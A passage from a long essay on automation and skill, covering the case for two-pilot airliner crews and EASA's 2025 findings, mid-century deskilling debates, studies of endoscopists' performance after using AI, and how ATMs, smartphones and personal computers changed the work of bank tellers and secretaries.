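On 2 July 1981 the task force reported that the DC-9-80 was safe with two pilots and that a third crew member would not be justified on safety grounds. It reached the same conclusion about the designs of the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310, provided they passed certification. Older aircraft with an engineer's panel still needed a flight engineer, so the job lasted until airlines retired those planes.

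A flight engineer's prospects depended partly on whether he was also a pilot. In 1961, a mediation ruling gave pilots the third cockpit seat at one airline, in a dispute with flight engineers that spread to other airlines. A pilot in that seat could hope to move to one of the other two, but an engineer trained only as a mechanic could not.

### Why two pilots remain

The head brakeman could take over the fireman's job of keeping watch, and the two pilots could take over what automation left of the flight engineer's work. A lone pilot would have nobody in the cockpit to check their work or take over if they collapsed. The railroads had accepted a similar argument for keeping firemen on passenger diesels. They could leave an engineer alone in a yard engine because the dead-man control would stop the engine if he collapsed, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air.

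Such emergencies are rare. McLucas and colleagues counted 59 cases of a US airline crew member becoming incapacitated in flight between 1971 and 1980. There were more than four million flights in 1980, and if the other years had about as many, that is roughly one case in 700,000 flights. None led to a fatal accident, because someone else could fly the aircraft. With a single pilot, several flights a year might have had nobody able to land them.

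A few telephone operators could handle the rare calls from thousands of lines that still needed a person, and one remote worker can help several driverless cars. But each flight needs its own crew, because a pilot has to be on board before anything goes wrong. Even so, pilots who mostly watch the automation can lose some of their skill at flying by hand.

Failure in flight is also much more harmful than failure in an elevator or a telephone exchange. A crash can kill hundreds of people, and McLucas and colleagues noted that it would also damage public confidence and the sales of airlines and manufacturers. A second pilot's pay is small compared with these losses, although airlines would save it on every flight.

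To certify an aircraft, the manufacturer has to show that the crew is large enough, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants the smaller crew. Emergency Board No. 154 had proposed the reverse for firemen, with the union having to show that removing a particular job was dangerous. The law also makes one pilot, the commander, responsible for the flight, which protects one job. ALPA argues today that the second pilot is needed because the pilot who is not flying watches the other for errors and can take over at once if the other is incapacitated.

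### Europe's 2025 findings

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls while the other sleeps. European rules currently require two pilots on all jet airliners. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on two possible changes. In "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot could fly alone during the cruise, which would let airlines carry fewer relief pilots on long flights. In "single-pilot operations", which might come later, one pilot would fly the whole flight alone.

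Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assessed the first proposal and expected each solo period to last 120 to 150 minutes. Under current guidance, a pilot on a two-person crew may rest for up to 45 minutes and then needs 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control.

The research included experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. In the A320 experiment, crews had trouble working as a team again when a problem forced the resting pilot to return early. The returning pilot had just woken up and did not know what had happened in the meantime. Crews had no specific procedure for briefing the returning pilot, so a better procedure might help. The experiment had few participants and did not show that grogginess made crews perform worse, although earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes.

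In the A350 experiment, most pilots found it hard to keep to the recovery period after waking. Several thought a fixed period was unrealistic, especially if the sleeping pilot was the commander.

Rutten and colleagues could not estimate how much new cockpit systems would help with these handovers, because manufacturers had not supplied the details. EASA concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that the first proposal is as safe as two-pilot flight. It named five concerns: fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks, physical needs such as toilet breaks, and detecting an incapacitated pilot. Under EASA's standard, the lack of proof is enough to keep the second pilot, even though it does not show that such flights would be more dangerous.

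EASA's conclusion, as worded, concerns the more modest proposal, in which one pilot would be alone only during the cruise. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) presented it as a conclusion about single-pilot airliners. If the more modest proposal cannot yet meet the standard, flying the whole route with one pilot is even further from meeting it.

In September 2025, AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* reported that EASA had no timetable for changing the rules and considered single-pilot airliners "not foreseeable in the next decade". Without regulatory support, Airbus's Dragonfly automation project may remain at the research stage for some years, according to Dubois's *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*.

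EASA now plans to focus on introducing advanced cockpit technology on two-pilot flights. These "smart cockpits" could reduce workload and monitor whether pilots are alert or incapacitated. EASA will consider smaller crews only if data from ordinary two-pilot flights show that the technology makes flying safer.

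## The debate over skill in automated work since 1958

Pilots who mostly watch automatic systems can get worse at flying by hand, but in the 1950s many people expected automation to make workers more skilled. They thought machines would do the heavy and repetitive work, and labourers would become technicians who ran and repaired the machines. In a 1955 article reprinted in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Impact of Automation* (1960), Edgar Weinberg expected complex control jobs to make up a growing share of employment and many less skilled jobs to become obsolete.

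One of Weinberg's own examples shows why this was uncertain. A new machine filled 800 cans of baby food a minute. The worker pressed the start and stop buttons, watched the machine, adjusted it and repaired it. Repairs took technical knowledge, while pressing buttons took almost none, and a factory could give the two tasks to different people.

### Bright's test

James Bright of Harvard Business School tested the expectation by studying 13 highly automated American plants, and published the results in *Automation and Management* (1958). He ranked machines on a 17-level scale by how much control they had taken over from the worker.

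| Levels | Who or what controls the work | Steps on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The worker | Bare hands, hand tool, powered hand tool, power tool guided by hand |
| 5–8 | A fixed mechanical cycle | Single cycle, programmed sequence, remote control, machine that starts when material arrives |
| 9–11 | The worker, responding to the machine's signals | Machine measures the work, signals errors, records results |
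| 12–17 | The machine, responding to its own measurements | Machine adjusts itself, rejects bad parts, chooses an action, corrects errors afterwards, corrects them during the work, anticipates them |

At the lower levels of mechanization, operators needed more skill as the level rose, because a power tool could do more than a hand tool and the worker still had to guide it. At higher levels the machines guided themselves, so operators needed less skill. Those whose machines measured and corrected their own work needed the least. Signal control had also reduced the skill elevator operators needed in the 1920s, when cars began to stop level with the floor automatically. Some repair workers needed new knowledge, particularly of electrical controls, but there were too few of these jobs to turn a plant's labourers into technicians.

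Bright based his conclusions on his own judgement of what each job required in a small number of plants. A single production line could also combine machines from several levels. But by the early 1960s other researchers had reached similar conclusions. Unterberger, an arbitrator of pay disputes, wrote in *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques* (1963) that the idea of a factory full of technicians had been "virtually dissipated".

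Unterberger added that the skill required on the same machine changed over time. While engineers were installing and debugging new equipment, the operator needed more skill than before, to catch errors before the machine ruined large amounts of material or damaged itself. Once the equipment ran smoothly, the operator no longer used that skill. Anyone who visited a plant in its first months would therefore have found good evidence that the work required more skill, though the increase might not have lasted.

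### Skill or responsibility

Unterberger twice had to decide what the same job in a pulp mill was worth. On his first visit, the operator stood beside two bleaching machines, testing the pulp, adjusting the water and adding chemicals. The smell was sometimes so bad that both men had to retreat to an air-conditioned room.

By the second visit, the operator worked in a control room in a white shirt, surrounded by dials. He was now responsible for all six machines in the plant, three times as many as before. He copied readings onto charts, although instruments were already recording them, mainly because the task kept him attentive. If something went wrong, he could usually only slow or stop the process and call someone. He often knew from experience which valve to turn, but he was not allowed to leave his post to turn it.

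The union wanted higher pay for the worker because he was responsible for more equipment. The company wanted to move the job down a grade because the work was less physically demanding and conditions were better. It also argued that the job's ratings for responsibility could fall because the worker could now do almost nothing to prevent damage. The two sides eventually dropped the case without a ruling.

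Both sides were using a points system in which skill carried at least half the weight. Bright had described an electrical company that counted skill three times and counted responsibility, demands on the worker and working conditions once each. Suppose automation cuts a job's skill score from 8 to 4 and raises its responsibility score from 4 to 8, while the other two scores stay at 5. The total falls from 38 to 30. If responsibility counts three times and skill once, the total rises from 30 to 38. The steel industry's weights were closer to this second set, with responsibility making up more than half the total. The same change can therefore count as an upgrade in one industry and a downgrade in another.

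In *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), the sociologist Robert Blauner argued that responsibility for a costly process gave chemical workers' jobs meaning and dignity, though he accepted that they had little of the manual skill of printers. He compared printing, textiles, car assembly and chemicals. Printers controlled their own work through their craft. Textile workers had less control, and car assembly workers had the least, because the line set their pace and each repeated a tiny part of the job. In chemical plants, where materials flow continuously through pipes and tanks, workers regained some of that control. They walked around, read instruments, chose their own pace while the process was stable and worked as a team when it was not.

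Blauner's argument was mainly about how workers experienced their jobs, so it does not contradict Bright's finding that they needed less skill. Part of Blauner's evidence was a survey from 1947, before most of the automation under debate. Duncan Gallie later compared oil refineries in Britain and France and found that workers with similar equipment had very different relations with management, so the technology alone did not produce the contented operator Blauner described.

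### Planning and doing

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith and the strongest opponent of the optimistic view, published *Labor and Monopoly Capital* in 1974. He used Bright's results but thought that machinery was only part of the explanation. He argued that employers separated the planning of work from doing it, so that managers and engineers decided how to do a job and workers carried out their instructions.

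Separating the two gave employers more control, because workers who did not understand the whole process found it harder to set their own pace. It also saved money. A ten-hour job done by a craftsman at $40 an hour costs $400. If only two of those hours require the craftsman's knowledge, and the employer hires someone at $20 an hour for the other eight, the job costs $240. This works only if the job is what Garicano, Li and Wu call a weak bundle, meaning that its tasks are easy to separate.

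Planning remained within the company. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman cites the Arkwrights' cotton business, which had only three clerks for 1,063 workers in 1801–4. A modern corporation has whole departments for design, production planning, quality control and the study of working methods. Braverman did not expect skilled workers to be safe in these departments, because they too employed many people under managers, who could divide office work in the same way.

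Braverman's account explains why a new machine can create skilled jobs without offering them to the people who used to do the work. But he measured other jobs against the craftsman's, and many factory workers had never been craftsmen. A labourer who moved from carrying materials to running a machine might have gained skill. Employers also don't always benefit from taking decisions away from workers, especially when materials vary or machines often fail.

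### Machinists, programmers and operators

Machine tools provide a good test of Braverman's argument because the same equipment allowed several ways of dividing the work. A machine tool cuts metal into parts. On a conventional one, a machinist read a drawing, planned the order of the cuts, set up the metal and guided the cutter by hand. On a numerically controlled machine, coded instructions on punched tape moved the cutter. Researchers at MIT demonstrated the method in 1952 with US Air Force funding.

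Many companies had programmers in an office write the instructions. The person at the machine, now often called an operator, loaded the metal, started the program and watched it run. Other companies had machinists write or correct programs themselves, which became easier in the 1970s when manufacturers built small computers into the machines.

| Task | Conventional machine | Office programming | Shop-floor programming |
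|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the cuts | Machinist | Programmer | Machinist or operator |
| Write the program | None needed | Programmer | Machinist or operator |
| Set up the metal and tools | Machinist | Operator or a separate setter | Machinist or operator |
| Guide the cutter | Machinist | Machine | Machine |
| Correct the program | None needed | Programmer | Machinist or operator |
| Watch for worn tools and faults | Machinist | Operator | Machinist or operator |

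The historian David Noble argued that managers' wish for control had influenced the design of the machines as well as their use. In the late 1940s, engineers had developed an alternative called record-playback. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. Programming therefore relied on the machinist's skill, but industry largely abandoned the method in favour of numerical control. Noble set out in *Forces of Production* (1984) to show that technology is "a political construct", meaning that its form depends partly on who has power over its design and use.

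Numerical control had advantages besides control over workers. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves that even a good machinist could hardly cut by hand, so recording a machinist's movements was not a practical way to make them. Noble's history shows that a workable alternative to numerical control existed for simpler parts, which refutes the idea that the technology required a separate programmer. It is weaker evidence that managers chose numerical control mainly to reduce the machinist's power.

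Differences between companies support the same point. In many American plants, only programmers and supervisors were allowed to change a program, though operators could slow the cutter when they saw trouble. At the Kongsberg weapons factory in Norway, where the union had negotiated over new technology, Noble found operators who routinely edited the programs. In American metalworking in the 1980s, Maryellen Kelley found that operators were more likely to write programs in small plants than in large ones, which could afford specialists.

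Job titles were a poor guide to the work. An "operator" in one plant might write programs, while a "machinist" in another kept the old title and pay but mostly loaded metal. A machinist's prospects depended less on the machine than on whether the employer had the programming done in the office and, if so, whether it hired programmers from the shop floor.

### The job and the average

By the 1980s, researchers who studied individual workplaces often reported that production jobs had come to require less skill, while those who studied the whole economy usually found that average skill had changed little or risen slowly. Both findings can be right, because the average depends on how many people hold each job as well as on how much skill each job requires.

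A hypothetical factory employs 80 machinists, whose work rates 5 on a scale of skill, and 20 engineers, whose work rates 8, for an average of 5.6. The factory then automates, replaces the machinists with 20 operators whose work rates 3, and increases the number of engineers to 30. The average rises to 6.0, although no job has become more skilled and running the machines takes much less skill than before. If the company hires the ten new engineers from universities, none of the machinists moves into more skilled work there.

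Kunst (2019), in *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers*, finds a version of this in manufacturing around the world since the 1950s. Economists usually compare production workers with white-collar staff, and because white-collar employment has grown, technological change appears to favour skill. Among production workers, however, automation reduced the demand for skilled craftsmen, which closed off jobs where people with little formal education could learn a valuable skill.

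The evidence supports Braverman's account of many craft jobs in manufacturing, but does not support a general fall in skill across the economy. It also contradicts the 1950s hope that labourers themselves would become technicians.

### Zuboff's mills

Shoshana Zuboff studied pulp and paper mills in the early 1980s, about twenty years after Unterberger's operator moved into his control room. In *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), she describes workers who had judged pulp by its feel and smell, and could tell from the sound of a machine whether it was running well. They found much of this knowledge hard to put into words. Computerised controls moved them away from the pulp, so they had to work out what was happening from numbers on a screen.

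Zuboff called the old abilities "action-centred" skills and the new ones "intellective" skills. Intellective skills meant understanding the process in the abstract, connecting one reading with another and testing an explanation against the data. An operator who saw a temperature rise had to imagine what was happening inside a tank nobody was looking at.

Computers could automate the work of a mill, and they also produced detailed information about it, an effect Zuboff called "informating". Operators could improve the process if managers shared this information and trained them to use it, but would end up watching screens they did not understand if managers kept it to themselves. Some managers were reluctant to share it because their authority rested on knowing more than the operators did.

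Zuboff's account explains how a job can lose one kind of skill and gain another, which a single scale like Bright's does not show. But Zuboff visited the mills while the systems were still fairly new, which is when operators need the most skill, according to Unterberger. Her interviews show that operators could use the new skills, but they cannot show how many operators still needed them once the controls worked well.

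### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) considers what happens when the controls do work well. She starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. People keep whatever the designer could not automate. These tasks may have little to do with one another, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do them.

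One of these tasks is to take over when the automatic system fails. This is harder than ordinary operation because something is already wrong and the usual actions may not work. Feigenbaum and Gross similarly thought that the calls telephone operators still handled after the introduction of dial needed more experienced operators. But in an automated plant, the person who takes over has had little recent practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while someone out of practice overshoots, has to correct the error, and may then be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own mistake.

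Knowledge fades in a similar way. People remember best what they use often, and they forget what they learn in a classroom if they don't practice it. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who suddenly has to take over has no time to do that.

The other task is to watch for failures. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something that hardly ever changes for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect failures, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making the operator write down readings, as the pulp mill did, does not help much, because people can copy numbers without thinking about them. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more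 information, nobody can check each decision as it happens.

The first people to supervise an automatic system had usually run the process by hand. Bainbridge warned that such systems depended on skills that the next generation of operators would never have the chance to learn. Employers now face a similar question about how junior software engineers will learn to judge code that AI agents write.

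Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly during each shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so training for extreme situations should teach general ways of solving problems rather than specific responses. If a process is simple and cheap to stop, the system should stop it automatically. The best automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

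Assigning more machines to each supervisor gives that person more practice but reduces the number of jobs. Suppose a machine needs a person once every 1,000 hours. A supervisor who watches one machine for 2,000 hours a year steps in twice. With ten machines, the supervisor steps in 20 times and stays in much better practice, but the employer needs only a tenth as many people. The supervisor also has to decide which machine to deal with first if two fail at once. Pilots can't get more practice this way because each flight needs its own crew.

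Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier experiments and examples. It makes a good case that skill can fade and attention can fail, but does not measure how often this causes harm in working plants. The effect should be larger where failures are rarer, since operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice.

### Doctors who find polyps with and without AI

A recent test comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

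Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI was introduced, while doctors were getting used to the system.

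Without AI, the doctors had found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

The same doctors worked in both periods, but their patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a lower share than they had found without it in the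 first, although the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. Either the doctors had become worse at searching and AI only partly made up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

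Even if AI did cause the fall, disuse is unlikely to explain it. The doctors had been practising for an average of almost 28 years, and they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the system and paid less attention when it was off. Doctors might recover from that change in behaviour more quickly than from a loss of skill.

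A Norwegian trial tested how doctors perform after AI is taken away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not require laboratory results.

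| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped only the less experienced group, and neither group was clearly better or worse after using it than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterwards, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A fall as large as the Polish estimate is outside that range, though the two studies measured different things. The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret because they had about 17 months to improve between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

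*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in the rooms without AI, and the others stayed about the same. The study is closer to the Polish arrangement than the Norwegian trial is, because its doctors worked with and without AI over the same period. But it was not randomised, and three years of extra experience could again have hidden a loss of skill.

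Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may be temporary, appearing while doctors use AI for some patients and fading once the AI is removed. That would explain why their result differs from the Polish one, but the Japanese study found no decline even while the AI was in use. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

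Bainbridge worried most about a supervisor who has not done the work by hand for years and has to take over without warning during a failure. None of the three studies tested this situation. The Polish and Japanese doctors kept examining patients without AI, and the Norwegian doctors knew when they would lose it. The supervisor Bainbridge described would probably do worse than any of them.

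## Bank tellers and secretaries, 1970s–2026

Unlike the workers Bainbridge worried about, who stay on to supervise an automatic system, bank tellers worked alongside the automated teller machine (ATM), doing what it could not do. There were still about half a million tellers forty years after the ATM arrived. Banks have cut teller jobs heavily since about 2010, although economists often cite tellers as proof that a job can survive automation. Secretaries lost typing to the managers they worked for, and many of those who remained became administrative assistants.

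### What the cash machine took over

Tellers cashed cheques, paid out withdrawals, took deposits, told customers their balances and made sure the cash in the drawer matched the day's records. The first American ATM began operating in 1969 at a Chemical Bank branch on Long Island, according to Conversable Economist (2015). The machine read the customer's account number from a magnetic stripe on a card, checked the balance with the bank's computer and paid out the cash. It could also take deposits.

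Customers were slow to use ATMs. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) cites a 1977 newspaper report on Citibank's $50 million investment in the machines. At a branch in Queens, most customers preferred to wait in line for a teller. But a transaction cost the bank 27 cents by machine and $1.07 by teller, and the machines worked at night. The United States had 31 ATMs per million people in 1975 and 1,135 per million in 2000.

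### Fewer staff, more branches

In *Toil and Technology*, Bessen (2015) gives two reasons why tellers kept their jobs. First, ATMs made branches cheaper to run. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, and banks used the savings to compete for customers by opening more branches. The number of urban branches rose by 43%. Second, the tellers' remaining work became more valuable. Tellers got to know customers, especially small businesses, and helped sell them loans and other services, a practice banks call "relationship banking".

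Bessen's figures imply a slight decline in teller employment rather than steady employment. If 100 branches with 20 tellers each become 143 branches with 13 each, the number of tellers falls from 2,000 to 1,859, or by 7%.

The staffing figures also cover all of a branch's employees, not only its tellers, since they match those in *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008), which counted all employees. That paper's 43% rise in urban branches covers only commercial banks, which were replacing savings associations, lenders that specialised in savings accounts and home loans. The combined number of urban branches rose by only 13%, so total branch staff probably fell by more than 7%. Tellers may have become a larger share of that staff, but these figures don't measure that share.

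The timing also casts doubt on how much the ATM explains. Staff per urban branch had already fallen from 20 to 16 by 1994, yet Bessen dates the rapid spread of ATMs to the mid-1990s. Banks did have about 100,000 machines by 1990, so ATMs could account for some of the early fall, but other office technology probably contributed.

### Machines or deregulation

In the 1980s and 1990s, many states relaxed their limits on where banks could open branches, and the federal Riegle-Neal Act, which took full effect in June 1997, let banks open branches across the country, according to the Cato Institute's *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*. Banks therefore gained the right to open more branches in the same years that ATMs made branches cheaper.

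Hannan and Hanweck tried to separate the causes of growth in bank branches by following more than 2,000 local markets from 1988 to 2004. When a state let banks open branches anywhere within its borders, its cities had about 10% more branches than they would otherwise have had, and its rural areas about 5% more. In cities, a 10% rise in population was associated with 7% more branches, and a 10% rise in income per person with 6% more.

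Total real disposable income in the United States grew by nearly 66% between 1988 and 2005. If the whole country had followed the pattern that Hannan and Hanweck found in cities, that growth alone would have produced over a third more branches, far more than actually opened. The calculation is rough, because a pattern across cities may not hold for a whole country, but it suggests that richer customers and looser laws could explain the new branches without the ATM.

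Hannan and Hanweck had no direct measure of technology, so they could not test Bessen's explanation. They found that markets where the number of branches grew faster also had larger cuts in staff per branch. This fits Bessen's account, but it would also happen if banks were opening small branches in supermarkets.

National totals also suggest that the ATM had only a modest effect on teller employment. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, puts the number of tellers at 500,000 in 1980 and about 550,000 in 2010, so their share of all jobs fell. The University of Michigan's Ford School gives just under 300,000 for 1970. If the two series are comparable, most of the growth came in the 1970s, when ATMs were still rare. Bessen attributes the surge in bank employment up to the early 1980s partly to deregulation. ATMs did not eliminate tellers' jobs before 2010, but the evidence that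 they created enough demand to save those jobs is weak.

Employers also had some choice about what the remaining job would be. *It's Not Just the ATMs*, a study of two American banks, found that the same kinds of technology affected tellers differently because the banks' managers followed different strategies. College-educated workers earned more after the changes.

The move into sales seems to have been limited. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, updated in August 2026, a teller may recommend a loan or a savings product but refers interested customers to someone else. Most of the other duties listed are old ones, such as accepting cheques, counting cash and answering questions about accounts. New tellers need a high school diploma and short on-the-job training. Their median pay in May 2025 was $43,030, about 16% below the median for all occupations.

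### Banking without the visit

Online banking had little visible effect on branches at first. A Federal Reserve (2018) note reports that 4% of households used it in 1995 and over 70% in 2016. Yet in 2016 about 84% of households with a bank account had visited a branch in the past year, almost all of them for more than just the ATM. The survey didn't ask how often people visited, so it could not detect customers who had gone from weekly visits to two a year.

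Customers could check a balance or move money between accounts on a home computer, but they still had to take paper cheques to the bank. Smartphones let them deposit a cheque by photographing it. Oks argues that phones, rather than ATMs, destroyed most teller jobs. The number of commercial bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30%. Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

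Counts of tellers vary widely between sources. Oks counts only full-time tellers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs, and Data USA's *Tellers*, a page on a public data website, uses Census Bureau surveys of households. Comparing Oks's figure for 2010 with the Bureau's for 2025 would wrongly suggest that the number of tellers had not changed.

| Source | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
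|---|---|---|---|
| Autor | 500,000 in 1980 | 550,000 in 2010 | +10% |
| Oks, full-time only | 332,000 in 2010 | 164,000 in 2022 | −51% |
| Data USA | 398,000 in 2014 | 248,000 in 2024 | −38% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 339,200 in 2025 | 294,500 in 2035 (projected) | −13% |

Branch closures explain only part of the fall. Even if the number of branches had dropped by the full 30%, a 51% fall in full-time tellers would still mean about 30% fewer per remaining branch. Banks may have replaced some with part-timers, but tellers at the remaining branches also had less to do. Hovet (2024), in *Too Many Tellers Or Too Few Transactions?*, reports that transactions per branch fell by 37% between 2019 and 2023. The data come from Curinos, a consultancy, and include the pandemic, which kept people away from branches for reasons unrelated to phones.

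Banks also had other reasons to close branches. When the number of branches reached its lowest level in a decade at the end of 2015, Fortune (2016) reported that low interest rates and regulation were squeezing banks' revenue, and that analysts thought banks should have closed more branches. Oks's case for phones rests mainly on timing, which cannot separate their effect from that of these pressures. But phones explain the decline in tellers better than the financial crisis does, because full-time teller numbers were about the same in 2010 as in 2007, before the crisis, and kept falling after the banks had recovered.

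The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of bank branches and the staff per branch to keep falling. Some banks have video kiosks, which let a teller in one place serve customers at several branches. A person still does the work, but the bank needs fewer tellers. Otis's 1950 Telestarter proposal would have created a similar arrangement for elevator operators. Newer ATMs can also issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes, leaving tellers with the most complex requests. The Bureau still expects about 26,800 teller openings a year, all to replace people who leave.

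### Why the second technology did more damage

Suppose 1,000 people visit a branch every day and the ATM serves 600 of them. Tellers still see 400, and they can use some of the time saved to sell services. If customers then start banking on their phones and visits fall to 300, and the ATM serves the same share, tellers see only 120 people, even though machines can do no more of the counter work than before.

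The ATM left tellers with tasks it could not do, such as selling credit cards, but those tasks depended on customers coming into the branch. Similarly, web searches and mobile phones meant that callers no longer needed to ask a directory assistance operator for a number. A worker can thus keep a job when a machine takes over part of it, yet still lose it when customers find another way to get what they want.

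### The argument over tellers and AI in 2026

Tellers became a standard example used to counter fears of automation just as their numbers were starting to fall. Bessen wrote in 2016 that full-time-equivalent teller employment had grown by 2% a year since 2000. By Oks's count, the number of full-time tellers had already dropped by 29% since 2010. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) still presented tellers as workers whose jobs had survived successful automation.

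US Vice President J. D. Vance used the example in an interview to play down fears about AI, saying there were more tellers today than when the ATM was created. Oks replied that there are far fewer. Whether there are more depends on the count, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for 2025 is above the Ford School's figure for 1970, but Data USA's figure for 2024 is below it. The workforce is also much larger than it was in 1970, and Vance's comparison leaves out the steep fall from the peak that every recent count shows.

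Others still draw the optimistic lesson. In *Fears Over AI Stealing Jobs Echo Worries* (The New York Sun, August 2026), the economic commentator Stephen Moore argues that once the machine counted the money, the work it couldn't do became more valuable. This is Bessen's second reason, and it describes the period before 2010 reasonably well. Autor had also used the example, but warned that it "should not be taken as paradigmatic", and that a teller who could count money but not build relationships with customers would do badly in a modern bank.

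Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, takes a position between the two, arguing that AI is still closer to the ATM phase than to the mobile banking phase. Oks largely agrees about the present. He thinks companies are mostly fitting AI into jobs designed for people, which will displace relatively few workers. He expects the larger losses to come when companies organise work around AI from the start.

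The two therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest, and neither treats tellers' history as a reason to expect the first phase to last. Banks took about forty years to get from the first ATM to widespread mobile banking, but that interval depended on when the smartphone was invented, so it is little help in predicting how long office workers will have with AI.

### How typing moved to the manager

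After telephone exchanges switched to dialing, many of the young women they would once have hired became secretaries. By 1984 the United States had around 18 million clerical and secretarial workers, about 18% of its workforce, according to Manthorpe's *The case of the disappearing secretary*. To send a memo, a manager dictated it to a secretary, who took it down in shorthand, typed it, made copies, sent them out and filed one. She also kept the manager's diary, answered the telephone and often made the coffee.

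The first word processors let typists correct a document without retyping it but left the rest of the work, including dictation, printing and filing, unchanged. Sellers promised up to 150% more output per secretary. A 1986 National Academies report nevertheless predicted little displacement, because secretaries did many different tasks and their working relationships mattered. In Garicano, Li and Wu's terms, the report treated the job as a strong bundle.

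Personal computers made it easier for managers to type for themselves. Manthorpe's mother, a secretary in Britain, went on maternity leave in 1982 and returned to find the bosses doing their own typing, "seemingly overnight". Her office probably changed earlier than most. This resembles self-service, except that the work moved to colleagues instead of customers. Managers now also format documents, arrange meetings, book travel and file expenses, so some secretarial work became unpaid extra work for better-paid staff.

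Typing also lost its association with women. The Irish Times' *Memo to AI* (2026) links this to the desktop computer, which turned the typewriter into a "keyboard". A manager who would once have thought typing beneath him could now see it as using a computer.

Total administrative employment did not fall at once. The number of stenographers, who specialised in taking dictation, declined, but companies needed more people to coordinate their work during the 1990s boom. The larger fall came later, as the number of typists and word processors in the United States dropped 82%, from about 250,000 around 2000 to about 45,000. Autor reports that clerical and sales jobs together grew as a share of employment from 1940 to 1980, then shrank from 1980 to 2010.

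### A new job or a new title

As managers took over typing, the title "secretary" increasingly gave way to "administrative assistant". The new title partly reflected a change in the work. Manthorpe quotes a 1994 newspaper article which said that secretaries were becoming part of a team and had to be assertive because several people competed for their time. A 1996 report by Britain's Institute for Employment Studies found that secretaries typed less but that employers expected better and more accurate work. They also took fewer detailed minutes, because managers often noted a few points themselves.

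Some secretaries had a worse experience. In 1986 the Washington Post reported that employers were giving office workers more to do because the workers had computers, and were using the computers to monitor them. A secretary who spent all day at a word processor had less varied work than one who also ran a manager's office.

But secretaries had always kept diaries, arranged meetings and decided which calls to put through. When typing disappeared, these duties became a larger share of the job, and an employer could call them coordination without adding any new duties. The new title therefore covered both new work for larger teams and what remained of the old job. Little of this work was supervisory in Sheridan's sense, because assistants mostly organised people's time and did not oversee an automatic system.

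A change of job title can mislead researchers. For example, a hypothetical company starts with 80 secretaries, who spend 60% of their time typing, and 20 administrative assistants, who spend 20%. Ten years later, it has 20 secretaries and 80 administrative assistants.

| | Secretaries' typing time | Assistants' typing time | Average for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
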